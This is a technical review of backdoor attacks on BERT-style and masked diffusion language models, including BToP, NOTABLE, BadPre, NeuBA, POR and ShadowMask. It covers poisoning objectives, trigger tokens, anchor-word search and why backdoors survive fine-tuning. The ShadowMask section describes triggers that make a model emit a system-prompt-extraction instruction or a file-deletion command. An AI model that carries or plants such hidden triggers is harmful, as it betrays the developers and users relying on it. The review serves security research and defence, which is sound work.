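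These experiments support the idea that a single trigger often leads to a single class in a new task, so an attacker who wants a choice of classes has to plant several triggers. The experiments are only indirect evidence about BToP, because the team planted its backdoors through labelled examples of a known task, used a new classification layer on a frozen model, and explicitly excluded prompt-based learning.

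## Binding triggers to words at the masked position

In BToP, the attacker fixes the mask vector and has to find out afterwards which label it produces. An attacker can also target the next step, word prediction, by training the model to predict particular words at [MASK] when a trigger is present. A trigger that makes the model predict "good" will usually lead to the class whose label word is "good" or something similar, so the attacker can often guess the label before anyone builds the classifier.

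### Random wrong words

The simplest attack of this kind makes the predictions wrong without steering them toward a chosen word. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) took sentences with a masked word, inserted a trigger such as "cf" at a random position, and replaced the correct answer with a random word from the training text. They then continued training BERT on a mixture of these examples and ordinary ones.

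This training removes information from the prediction but doesn't favour any class. Suppose the random answer is word v with probability q(v), independent of the sentence. The average loss on triggered text is then −Σ_v q(v) log p(v), which is lowest when p(v) = q(v) for every word. The best prediction is therefore the same for every triggered sentence, with each word's probability equal to its overall frequency among the random answers.

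Chen and colleagues tested BadPre with conventional fine-tuning on ten tasks, not on prompt-based classifiers. Eight tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the other two were question answering and finding names in text. With a trigger present, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.2% for a clean model and 51.3% for the backdoored one. On MNLI, which has three classes, it was 83.9% and 33.0%. The backdoored model's scores on both tasks are about what guessing would give. On clean text, most scores fell by less than 1%, although accuracy on RTE dropped from 65.7% to 60.7%.

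The backdoored classifiers, however, probably gave every triggered text the same label rather than guessing. For tasks with two sentences per input, Chen and colleagues tried the trigger in each sentence. Accuracy on RTE was 47.29% both times. On MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, it was 31.62% both times, and the classifier didn't recognise a single matching pair. Random guesses would be unlikely to produce identical scores. BadPre's attacker can't choose the label, because all five triggers received the same training and presumably lead to the same class, whereas BToP's six targets give the attacker several chances to reach a different one.

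Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the masked word with its antonym, and this attack failed. On SST-2, the backdoored model still classified 92.3% of triggered texts correctly. They suspect that the training changes little because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. It is unclear whether the attack would also fail against a prompt-based classifier, because such a classifier directly compares words like "good" and "bad" at [MASK], and the antonym training targets that comparison.

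### NOTABLE's objective

NOTABLE replaces the random words with chosen ones, called anchor words. Mei and colleagues train the model on clean texts x with answers z and on triggered texts x' with anchor words z':

L = Σ_x −log p([MASK] = z | T(x)) + Σ_x' −log p([MASK] = z' | T(x'))

Both parts use the ordinary masked-word loss. The first preserves normal behaviour and the second plants the backdoor. T stands for the template, but Mei and colleagues also write that they bind triggers to anchors without adding any prompt, so it is unclear what the poisoned inputs looked like.

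The effect on the mask vector follows from the softmax formula. If one leaves out BERT's extra output layer, the quickest way to reduce −log p(z') is to move the mask vector in the direction

w_z' − Σ_u p(u) w_u

This direction points towards the anchor's word vector and away from the average of all word vectors weighted by their current probabilities. BToP sets a target value for every entry of the mask vector, whereas NOTABLE requires only that the anchors score higher than other words, so the vector can still vary from text to text.

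The attacker doesn't need to guess the developer's exact label words, because words with related uses tend to have similar vectors. Suppose the attacker bound the trigger to "good", with the made-up vector (2, 2), and the trigger produces the mask vector (1, 1). The developer of a film review classifier chose "great", with the vector (3, 1), and "terrible", with (2, −1). These words score 4 and 1, so the classifier answers "positive" with 95% confidence. But if the label words were "politics", (1, 2), and "sports", (2, 1), both would score 3, and the trigger wouldn't favour either class.

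Mei and colleagues therefore focus on tasks with two opposing answers. They suggest handling more classes by binding several triggers to anchors with different meanings, but they don't test this on a task like news classification, where the attacker would have to anticipate the topics.

### Finding anchor words

Mei and colleagues picked five common label words by hand as positive anchors ("yes", "true", "good", "real" and "harmless") and five as negative anchors ("no", "false", "bad", "fake" and "hate"). They then searched the model's vocabulary for 25 more of each.

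The search starts with labelled texts from datasets with long passages. The model computes a mask vector h for each text, and a simple classifier learns to predict the text's class y from that vector:

p(y | h) ∝ exp(h · α_y + β_y)

Here α_y is a list of learned weights for class y, and β_y is a learned constant. Mei and colleagues then put each vocabulary word's output vector into the formula in place of h. After removing tokens that weren't proper words, they kept the highest-scoring words for each class. This works because mask vectors and word vectors have the same number of dimensions and the model compares them by dot product. The weights α_y describe a direction typical of, say, positive texts, and the search finds words whose vectors point in that direction.

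Some of the resulting words make obvious sense, such as "admiration" and "applause" on the positive side and "disgusting" and "unacceptable" on the negative side. Others don't, including "clarinet", "parachute" and "stallion" on the positive side and "instead" and "default" on the negative side. The search looks for a direction in the model's vector space, and a word can lie in that direction without having a positive or negative meaning.

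Mei and colleagues built their poisoned data from Yelp reviews and SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In 10% of the texts, they inserted the trigger "cf" once in the middle and bound it to the positive anchors. Binding it to the negative anchors, or using separate triggers for the positive and negative anchors, worked about equally well, with success rates of at least 99.6% on SST-2 and IMDB.

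### Results on six tasks

Mei and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, on six tasks. In CB, the only task with three classes, the model classifies one statement as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset | BERT, no backdoor | BERT, backdoor | DistilBERT, no backdoor | DistilBERT, backdoor |
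|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11.2 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | 18.5 | 100.0 | 11.3 | 98.9 |
| Twitter | 9.2 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 98.3 |
| BoolQ | 9.3 | 91.3 | 11.5 | 90.8 |
| RTE | 47.3 | 100.0 | 50.4 | 100.0 |
| CB | 18.2 | 93.9 | 18.2 | 95.5 |

The backdoor's success rate ranged from 90.8% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points and rose slightly in two cases.

In the columns for models without a backdoor, the success rate on SST-2 is 11.2%. It would have been around 50% if the test had included texts that already belonged to the target class, because an untampered model would have assigned most of those to that class anyway. Mei and colleagues must therefore have put triggers only into texts from other classes. This means that on RTE, the untampered BERT assigned nearly half of these texts to the target class by mistake. The backdoor itself added about 50 percentage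 points on RTE, compared with about 90 on SST-2 and Twitter.

Mei and colleagues list between 2,490 and 10,000 training examples per task for the five two-class datasets. BToP's main experiments were few-shot, with 16 or 64 examples per class, so this backdoor survived much more training on clean data. Mei and colleagues also found that it works after conventional fine-tuning and mostly withstands three defences.

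NOTABLE put the trigger in the middle of the text during both poisoning and testing. This is a harder position than BToP's, which was always between the text and the template, and it makes NOTABLE's results more convincing for long inputs like IMDB reviews.

### The choice of words and the poisoning rate

Mei and colleagues repeated the poisoning with only the hand-picked words, and again with only the searched ones, to see how much each source of anchors contributes.

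| Anchor words | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked only | 99.0 | 98.5 | 70.1 |
| Searched only | 100.0 | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Each set has a weak spot, but the combination does not. Mei and colleagues attribute the 70.1% on Twitter to the many nonsense words in tweets, which they think prevent the hand-picked anchors from matching the developer's label words. That explanation is doubtful because the hand-picked list contains "harmless" and "hate", the label words Xu and colleagues used for hate speech on Twitter. If Mei and colleagues used them too, the attacker had trained on the exact label words and still succeeded less often. Another possible reason is the poisoning data. SST-2 and IMDB contain reviews, as Yelp does, but neither poisoning dataset resembles tweets.

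Mei and colleagues used hand-written verbalizers for the later tasks in this experiment but did not list the words. If these were words like "good" and "bad", the test provides little evidence about how well the attack works when the developer picks label words the attacker didn't anticipate.

The attack also works with less poisoned data, though less reliably. When only 1% of the texts contained the trigger, the success rate was 98.6% on SST-2, 83.2% on IMDB and 81.1% on Twitter. At 5%, it was 100% on all three datasets.

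### Where the model stores the response

Mei and colleagues argue that the backdoor lies in attention. They noticed that changing a prompt's wording or position hardly affects clean accuracy, and concluded that attention can form shortcuts between a few decisive words, whatever the prompt. To test this, they froze parts of BERT during poisoning. The embedding is the table of input vectors, and the encoder is the stack of layers after it. The last column repeats the success rates for an untampered BERT.

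| Dataset | Nothing frozen | Embedding frozen | Encoder frozen | No poisoning at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 11.2 |
| IMDB | 99.9 | 99.5 | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| Twitter | 100.0 | 99.8 | 14.6 | 9.2 |

The attacker has to change the encoder, since freezing it nearly eliminates the attack, while freezing the embedding makes almost no difference. With the encoder frozen, the success rate on IMDB is lower than that of a model without a backdoor, and a substantial effect remains only on SST-2.

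The experiment doesn't show that the backdoor depends on changes to attention, because freezing the encoder also freezes each layer's feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds about two thirds of the layer's weights. Attention must play some part, since the trigger and [MASK] are different tokens and only attention moves information between them. But the clean model's attention may already pass enough information about a rare token like "cf" to [MASK], and the poisoning might then mainly change how the feed-forward networks respond to it. Freezing only the attention weights, and then only the feed-forward networks, would help to separate their effects. The best evidence for a change in attention comes from Shen and colleagues, who saw the [CLS] token attend strongly to the trigger in a model with the POR backdoor.

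Mei and colleagues also use this result to explain why NOTABLE outperforms BToP. They say that NOTABLE plants its backdoor in the encoder, while BToP and similar attacks plant theirs "at the embedding level". This seems to confuse two meanings of "embedding". The vector that BToP fixes is the encoder's output at [MASK], which Xu and colleagues call an output embedding, not an entry in the table of input vectors. BToP's training also has to change the encoder to produce that output. When Shen and colleagues swapped the input tables of a clean model and one backdoored with POR, an attack closely related to BToP, the backdoor stayed with the encoder layers. Both kinds of attack therefore probably store their backdoors in the encoder.

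### Comparison with BToP and BadPrompt

Mei and colleagues compared NOTABLE with BToP on classifiers that used either hand-written prompts or prompts found by an algorithm. For prompts made of trained vectors, they compared NOTABLE with *BadPrompt* (2022), which attacks such prompts with triggers selected for each text. These tests used P-tuning on RoBERTa-large. The table gives success rates in percent.

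| Prompt | Attack | SST-2 | BoolQ | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | BToP | 98.5 | 80.1 | 93.5 |
| Hand-written | NOTABLE | 100.0 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
| Found by an algorithm | BToP | 86.7 | 15.3 | 76.9 |
| Found by an algorithm | NOTABLE | 100.0 | 92.3 | 99.8 |
| Trained vectors | BadPrompt | 60.2 | 49.1 | 65.9 |
| Trained vectors | NOTABLE | 99.5 | 88.0 | 99.9 |

NOTABLE did better in every case, and its success rate barely depended on the prompt. Clean accuracy was nearly the same under NOTABLE as under the competing attacks, so NOTABLE didn't do better by damaging the model more.

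The comparison puts BadPrompt at a disadvantage. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that BadPrompt assumes the user adopts the poisoned model unchanged, whereas in their test the user retrained it on clean data. The result shows that BadPrompt performs poorly after retraining, which it wasn't designed for.

BToP is supposed to survive the developer's choices, but it works less well with automatically found prompts. Mei and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed mask vector, which they think changes easily with the pattern of the prompt, but they didn't measure the vector. Another possible explanation is that automatic methods can choose new label words as well as new templates, and new label words can change the label that a fixed vector produces. The trigger would then still control the prediction but give the wrong class, which Mei and colleagues count as a failure. They don't say how many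 of BToP's six triggers they tried, or whether they first checked which label each one gives. On BoolQ, BToP's 15.3% is not far above the 9.3% for an untampered BERT, so the trigger there had either lost most of its effect or mostly led to the other answer. Counting how often any of the six triggers changed the prediction would have shown which explanation was right.

The attacks also used different training texts. BToP uses plain Wikipedia sentences, while NOTABLE uses labelled reviews and questions that resemble SST-2 and BoolQ. Some of NOTABLE's advantage could come from this similarity. A fairer test would train both attacks on the same texts, with a target vector for BToP and anchor words for NOTABLE.

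### BToP and the developer's templates

Mei and colleagues also make the stronger claim that BToP requires developers to use manual prompts the attacker designates, and they present NOTABLE as the remedy.

BToP's original experiments contradict this. Xu and colleagues poisoned the model without templates, using plain text in which [MASK] replaced an ordinary word. They added templates only when they built the classifiers, and the attack worked with all four templates on every dataset.

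A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. Xu and colleagues wrote all the templates and label words themselves and didn't test prompts found by an algorithm. The figures from Mei and colleagues suggest that BToP is less dependable with such prompts, at least for an attacker who wants a particular label. Nothing in either paper suggests that the attacker has to choose the prompt.

### Models that write text by filling masks

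A recent attack applies similar training to masked diffusion language models. Such a model starts with an answer of only [MASK] tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats until no masks remain. During training, it learns to restore hidden tokens in texts where the share of hidden tokens varies.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, changed the way the training hides tokens. Their attack, ShadowMask, leaves clean examples alone. In a poisoned example, the text to be restored contains a message chosen by the attacker, and each token has one of three fates:

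- it stays visible with probability α
- it becomes the trigger word with probability (1 − α)ρ
- it becomes [MASK] with probability (1 − α)(1 − ρ)

The value of α varies during training, and the attacker chooses ρ. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary masking. Cao and colleagues used ρ = 1 in their main experiments on a small model, so the trigger word replaced every hidden token. With the trigger "scooted", the message "output your system prompt immediately" might become "output scooted system scooted immediately", and the model has to restore the original. The loss is the usual one for such models, except that it also covers the positions hidden by the trigger. The poisoned examples also contain the trigger in the input, so a single "scooted" in a user's text is later enough to make the model produce the message.

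Like NOTABLE, ShadowMask trains the model to predict chosen words at masked positions. But its attacker knows the desired output in advance and doesn't depend on a developer's label words. The attack also controls many positions at once, and it counts as successful only if the output begins with the attacker's message, token for token.

Cao and colleagues compared ShadowMask with ordinary data poisoning, which uses similar poisoned examples but normal masking. They tested both on a model with 139 million parameters, either training it from scratch or continuing to train part of a clean model. The trigger "scooted" produced an instruction to reveal the system prompt, and "smirked" produced a command that deletes a user's files. The table shows success rates when 1% of the examples were poisoned.

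| Training text and trigger | From scratch, ordinary poisoning | From scratch, ShadowMask | Clean model, ordinary poisoning | Clean model, ShadowMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, "scooted" | 93.4 | 100 | 3.9 | 98.4 |
| WikiText-103, "smirked" | 82.8 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 100 |
| OpenWebText, "scooted" | 71.9 | 100 | 1.6 | 90.2 |
| OpenWebText, "smirked" | 77.3 | 92.9 | 84.4 | 91.4 |

ShadowMask was better in all eight comparisons, although its success rate was sometimes below the "near-100%" that Cao and colleagues give in their summary. The advantage was largest with very little poisoned data. When the model was trained from scratch at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ShadowMask succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases and ordinary poisoning in at most 9%. The gap narrowed with more poisoned data, and at 2.5% ordinary poisoning succeeded in over 90% of cases with "smirked" in all four settings.

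Ordinary poisoning did especially badly when the message was a single word. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its success rates for the two triggers were 0% and 1.6%, while ShadowMask's were 87.5% and 100%. NOTABLE also relies on poisoned examples, but it controls a single position successfully. This is probably because its loss covers only the word at [MASK], whereas in the diffusion model the poisoned word is a small part of a 254-token output.

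The attack also worked on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model that answers questions. The backdoored model produced the message for every triggered question. Another language model rated its answers to 256 clean questions, and 82.0% passed, compared with 85.3% after clean fine-tuning. For a version with an emoji trigger, paraphrasing the questions lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 100% to 94.9%, but lowered the share of passing answers from 82.8% to 66.4%. Cao and colleagues didn't test the attack on classifiers like Kumar's, which compare "yes" with "no" at one [MASK], so it is unknown whether ShadowMask could control those.

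The evidence on clean fine-tuning is thin. Cao and colleagues trained a backdoored model on clean WikiText-103 for up to 75,000 further steps, as many as its original training took. In a harsher version of this test, they replaced tokens in the clean texts with the trigger word, so that the model had to learn to restore ordinary text from it. But they give no success rates for either version, and conclude only that ShadowMask persists better than ordinary poisoning.

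*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares several authors with the ShadowMask study, reports that clean fine-tuning leaves both ShadowMask and a similar attack, BadDLM, intact. It also reports a way to remove these backdoors by identifying the trigger and then training the model on 512 clean prompts to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself. Across the two attacks and four models, the average success rate fell from 95% to 1%.

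## Why prompt-based fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it could erase a planted response without the developer ever suspecting one. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. BToP and NOTABLE mostly escape it, and there are three common explanations:

- A prompt-based classifier takes its answer from the token the attacker poisoned and adds no new layer.
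- Training on a few examples changes the weights only slightly.
- The user's examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them trains the model to respond to it differently.

The explanation about the poisoned token is the only one specific to prompts, and it has the weakest support. Backdoors also survive conventional fine-tuning, often on tens of thousands of examples.

### Using the poisoned token without a new layer

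Prompt-based fine-tuning continues the word prediction the model already performs, so Xu and colleagues expected it to change the model little. A text containing a trigger would then still produce a mask vector near that trigger's target.

To check this, they fine-tuned a model with the BToP backdoor and plotted its mask vectors for texts with and without the trigger "cf". The two groups were clearly separate, so the trigger still had a strong effect after fine-tuning. But the plot doesn't show how close the triggered vectors stayed to their target, since they could have moved far from it and still formed a separate group. It also doesn't compare the prompt-based classifier with one fine-tuned without a prompt, so it can't show that the prompt preserved the backdoor.

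NOTABLE's backdoor works even after conventional fine-tuning, which doesn't use the [MASK] token or the original output layer. Mei and colleagues tested eight triggers on SST-2, IMDB and Twitter, and the success rates ranged from 98.5% to 100%. This is surprising because NOTABLE trains the model only to predict certain words at [MASK], while a conventional classifier uses the vector at [CLS]. The poisoning probably changes layers that process every token, so the trigger affects [CLS] as well. BadPre, which also poisons only word prediction, worked with conventional fine-tuning too.

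NeuBA targets [CLS] directly. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, fine-tuned poisoned models on the full SST-2, OLID (offensive tweets) and Enron (spam emails) datasets. The table gives success rates in percent for each of the two labels.

| Dataset | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 100.0 and 93.0 | 96.7 and 99.7 |
| OLID | 12,380 | 99.9 and 91.9 | 100.0 and 100.0 |
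| Enron | 21,716 | 99.2 and 92.5 | 100.0 and 100.0 |

These figures are averages over five runs, but they use the best of six triggers for each label. Individual triggers can be much weaker. When Shen and colleagues tested the poisoned BERT that the NeuBA team published, one trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time and the other five between 6.5% and 29.8%. Their own attack, POR, averaged 78.3% with the same six triggers. Shen and colleagues had an interest in showing that POR was better, but their result is compatible with the NeuBA figures because an attacker needs only one good trigger per label.

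POR also survived conventional fine-tuning on 8,000 examples. Shen and colleagues counted the copies of a trigger they had to insert before the classifier changed its answer, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor. In models with a single planted trigger, the average was 1.0 on SST-2, where texts are short, 1.5 on IMDB, and 5.0 on Enron.

A new layer therefore doesn't remove the backdoor, but its random starting weights make the outcome less predictable. In the NeuBA experiments, both a trigger's success rate and the label it produced changed from run to run. For BERT on SST-2, the success rate for the negative label averaged 93.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points.

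### Phrases that mislead untampered models

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment without poisoning, which offers the best evidence that prompt-based fine-tuning preserves more of the original model's behaviour. They searched for short phrases that cause errors in an ordinary RoBERTa-large, then tested whether the same phrases cause errors in classifiers built from it. They call this attack AToP (Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning).

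The search starts with a random phrase and inserts it near a [MASK] in Wikipedia text. It then replaces one token at a time to make the correct word at [MASK] as improbable as possible:

minimise (1/|D|) Σ log p([MASK] = y | x, t)

Here t is the phrase, x is a text from the set D, and y is the word that [MASK] replaced. Each search used 512 texts and kept the five best candidates at every step. One resulting phrase was "Videos Loading Replay". Xu and colleagues trace such phrases to leftovers from web pages in the training data. That probably doesn't fully explain them, because five-token phrases found on RoBERTa-large also changed an average of 41% of correct predictions by classifiers built on BERT-large, which was trained on books and Wikipedia.

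For conventional fine-tuning, they searched instead for phrases that move the [CLS] vector as far as possible from where it would be without the phrase. In both cases, they tried three phrases per text and counted successes as they had for BToP. The table shows percentages averaged over the six datasets. The prompt-based tests used the phrases designed for each template position.

| Phrases | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Conventional fine-tuning |
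|---|---|---|
| Random, three words | 12.4 | 4.8 |
| Searched, three tokens | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| Random, five words | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Searched, five tokens | 49.9 | 9.3 |

With prompt-based fine-tuning, phrases found by the search succeeded nearly three times as often as random phrases. With conventional fine-tuning, the search raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points for the longer phrases and not at all for the shorter ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that conventional fine-tuning weakens the phrases because it moves the [CLS] vector, which shifts drastically in their plots.

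However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two searches had different goals. The first placed the phrase within a few words of [MASK], imitating a prompt, and directly targeted the prediction that the later classifier would use. The second only looked for phrases that moved a vector, and a large movement doesn't necessarily change the class. The plots also show that adding a phrase hardly moved the [CLS] vector. If this was already true before fine-tuning, the search had found weak phrases, and fine-tuning had little to erase. Xu and colleagues say only that they have not yet managed to find better ones.

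Planted triggers are also stronger than these phrases. AToP phrases usually shifted the mask vector noticeably, but less than BToP's triggers did. More training examples reduced AToP's success rate, while BToP's barely changed with up to 128 shots. A phrase that happens to confuse the model may need only a small correction, whereas BToP's training pushes the mask vector to the same distant target thousands of times. AToP's results therefore suggest that prompt-based fine-tuning preserves weak tendencies of the original model that conventional fine-tuning doesn't. The results for NOTABLE, NeuBA and POR show that a planted response can be strong enough to survive both kinds of fine-tuning.

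### How far the weights can move

With few examples, fine-tuning makes few updates, and each update is small. One can estimate the size of the change from the settings of the BToP experiments. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes with a learning rate of 0.00001, using an algorithm called AdamW. Leaving aside a small extra term called weight decay, AdamW changes each weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

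where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients for that weight, and v is a running average of their squares. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the weight. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same, m and √v have the same size and the weight moves by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. A single step can exceed η when a large gradient follows many tiny ones, but η times the number of steps is a reasonable upper estimate for the total.

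A two-class task with 16 shots per class has 32 examples. Assuming a batch size of four examples per update, one pass takes 8 updates and ten passes take 80. Each weight then moves by at most about 80 × 0.00001 = 0.0008. The table compares this with larger datasets, including two from the NeuBA experiments, which used a batch size of 32, five passes and a learning rate of 0.00002.

| Setting | Examples | Steps | Upper estimate of change per weight |
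|---|---|---|---|
| 16 shots, two classes | 32 | 80 | 0.0008 |
| 128 shots, two classes | 256 | 640 | 0.0064 |
| Larger dataset, same settings | 32,000 | 80,000 | 0.8 |
| NeuBA on OLID | 12,380 | 1,935 | 0.04 |
| NeuBA on SST-2 | 67,349 | 10,525 | 0.21 |

A typical weight in such a model is a few hundredths in size, so 0.0008 is a change of perhaps 2%. The estimate of 0.8 for 32,000 examples is far larger than the weights. Real changes would be much smaller, because gradients vary from batch to batch and developers often lower the learning rate during training. The estimate is therefore useful mainly for 16 shots, where even the maximum change is small.

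Small changes can still have a large combined effect. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 1,024 inputs, each either 1 or −1, by its own weight and adds up the results. If every weight moves by 0.0008 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.82. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers of such units, which helps explain how 80 steps can turn a language model into a good classifier. But if the weight changes are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, most of their effects cancel out, and the sum typically changes by only √1,024 × 0.0008, or about 0.03.

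This difference may explain why the classifier learns its task while the backdoor survives. The updates follow the activation patterns that clean texts produce. If a triggered text produces very different patterns, the same updates should affect it much less. In practice the patterns will overlap, so the effect on a triggered text probably lies between the two figures.

The small number of updates in few-shot training may help a backdoor survive, but it isn't necessary. Xu and colleagues found that BToP's success rate hardly changed between 16 and 128 shots, even though 128 shots meant eight times as many updates. NeuBA remained effective on SST-2 after up to 10,525 steps, about 130 times as many as in the 16-shot example, and at twice the learning rate.

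Training can still erase a backdoor if it changes the model enough. Zhang and colleagues found that NeuBA's success rate on BERT fell significantly as they raised the learning rate, though high learning rates also risked lowering clean accuracy. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT with nine POR triggers on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. With small datasets, the number of copies of a trigger needed to change the answer stayed about the same for most triggers. At 128,000 reviews, that number began to rise for most triggers, and the model had largely lost its response to two of them, "serendipity" and an emoticon. At 512,000 reviews, the attack no longer worked.

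Few developers have that much labelled data. Shen and colleagues found that most of the Hugging Face classification datasets they checked had fewer than 100,000 examples. Their results also varied between triggers. With 8,000 reviews, the emoticon needed only about half as many copies as "Don Quixote", but with 16,000 it needed far more. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed number of examples to make a model safe.

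Repeating the same examples had less effect. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 passes, most triggers weakened somewhat in the early passes and then stabilised. With their usual 8,000 reviews, 25 passes is 200,000 training examples, more than a single pass through 128,000 different reviews. They argue that once the model has learned the task, more passes give it no new information, whereas new reviews keep changing it. If they are right, the variety of examples matters more than the number of updates, and the step counts above only roughly indicate how likely a backdoor is to survive.

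### Triggers missing from the user's data

A developer's training examples will almost never contain a rare token like "cf", so they don't pair triggered text with its correct label, and the loss doesn't directly penalise the planted response.

It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning leaves the trigger untouched. This is nearly true for the trigger's entry in the table of input vectors. The model looks up that entry only when the token appears in a text, so a missing token contributes no gradient through the input. But BERT and RoBERTa use the same table in the output layer to score words. If the loss covers the whole vocabulary, the gradient for the vector of word v is

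(p(v) − c) · h

where h is the mask vector and c is 1 if v is the correct word and 0 otherwise. For "cf", this is p(cf) · h, which is tiny but not zero. AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of nearly full size. After 80 steps, each number in the vector for "cf" could have moved by almost 0.0008, as much as any other weight.

This happens only with some implementations. Many compute the loss from the scores of the label words alone, so "cf" receives no gradient unless the developer chose it as a label word. Conventional fine-tuning doesn't use the word scores at all, so in this respect it protects the trigger's vector slightly more than prompt-based fine-tuning does.

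Weight decay also changes the vector, because it pulls every weight towards zero. With the settings of the BToP experiments, it shrinks each weight by one ten-millionth of its value per step. That adds up to 0.0008% after 80 steps and 0.8% after 80,000, so it can hardly remove a backdoor.

The layers after the input table matter more. They hold the POR backdoor, and every text passes through them, so clean examples change the weights that process the trigger. If these layers stop responding to the input vector for "cf", leaving that vector unchanged does little to protect the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) makes the same point, and notes that fine-tuning changes the later layers more than the early ones. Its attack plants the trigger response in the early layers, where it is more likely to survive.

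AToP triggers such as "Videos Loading Replay" are unlikely to occur in film reviews or news, yet they became less effective as Xu and colleagues added training examples. This suggests that fine-tuning can change the model's response to a phrase the training data doesn't contain, though the evidence is imperfect because the individual words may occur there.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rare triggers survive fine-tuning better. They linked every token to the 500 tokens with the most similar input vectors, and used these links to sort tokens into four levels. Level 1 tokens appeared in the fine-tuning data, level 2 tokens were neighbours of level 1 tokens, and so on. They drew six tokens at random from each level and tested them as triggers on BERT. Level 1 triggers did much worse than the others, with an average success rate below 20% on Enron. Success rates rose and became more consistent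 as the triggers became less similar to the fine-tuning data. This is the clearest evidence that a trigger's absence from the fine-tuning data helps to preserve the backdoor.

Shen and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict it. They planted POR triggers that were ordinary English words, then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 Amazon reviews containing those words. In a second model, they included words that express an opinion about a product. The table shows some of the results, with the first three words from the first model and the rest from the second.

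| Trigger | Appearances in the reviews | Copies needed to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.7 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.3 |
| useful | 128 | 3.5 |
| can | 2,435 | 2.1 |
| great | 2,886 | 8.4 |
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| disappointed | 492 | 2.6 |

Frequency alone didn't determine how well a trigger survived fine-tuning. "The" remained one of the strongest triggers although it appeared about five times per review on average, while "bad" and "great" nearly stopped working. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for sentiment changes how the model processes words that matter for sentiment but has little effect on how it processes other words.

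The two findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a trigger word from a text that activates the backdoor. Shen and colleagues inserted each trigger five times per text during poisoning, and found that a few occurrences of "the" in a normal review did not produce the planted vector. The reviews therefore contained the word but rarely the pattern that activates the backdoor, so training on them put little pressure on the model to change its response to that pattern. The nine ordinary words in the first model needed 3.0 copies on average, compared with 2.4 for nine rare words such as "linchpin" in another POR model. Appearing in the data may therefore have weakened the ordinary triggers somewhat. The NeuBA experiments normally used a single copy of the trigger, so a trigger that needed three copies would have counted as a failure.

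BToP and NOTABLE use triggers like "cf", and the absence of these tokens from the fine-tuning data is probably an important reason their backdoors survive. But this doesn't explain why prompt-based fine-tuning in particular would preserve a backdoor, since "cf" is just as rare in conventional fine-tuning data.

### Separating the causes

Testing whether prompts matter would require adapting the same poisoned model with prompt-based and conventional fine-tuning while keeping everything else the same. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest is the NOTABLE test, where the trigger "cf" had success rates of 100% on SST-2, IMDB and Twitter with prompts, and 100%, 100% and 99.5% without. Mei and colleagues planted eight triggers for the test without prompts and normally one for the test with them, so the poisoned models probably differed. More importantly, both sets of results are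 so close to 100% that they could hide a real difference in how firmly the backdoor was in place. Harder conditions, such as more training data or a higher learning rate, might reveal one.

Xu and colleagues compared the two fine-tuning methods only with phrases found in an untampered model, and didn't test BToP with conventional fine-tuning. Such a test would be hard to interpret because BToP sets a target only for the vector at [MASK]. A failure at [CLS] could mean that the trigger didn't control [CLS] even before fine-tuning.

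Other studies compare adaptation methods, but they vary how many weights they train. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model that carried the POR backdoor. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the output for a triggered text stayed close to the planted vector. When they trained all the weights, the output moved away and the model predicted the correct label. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also reports that models tend to lose their backdoors when all weights are trained and keep them otherwise. The backdoors in that study tie a trigger to a known label, so they may be easier or harder to erase than a fixed mask vector.

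These results are evidence against the idea that prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model less than conventional fine-tuning does, since both update all the weights. They also confirm that clean examples can erase the response to a trigger they don't contain. But Kim and colleagues give only one example, and the NeuBA and POR experiments show that the backdoor often still works after all the weights are trained.

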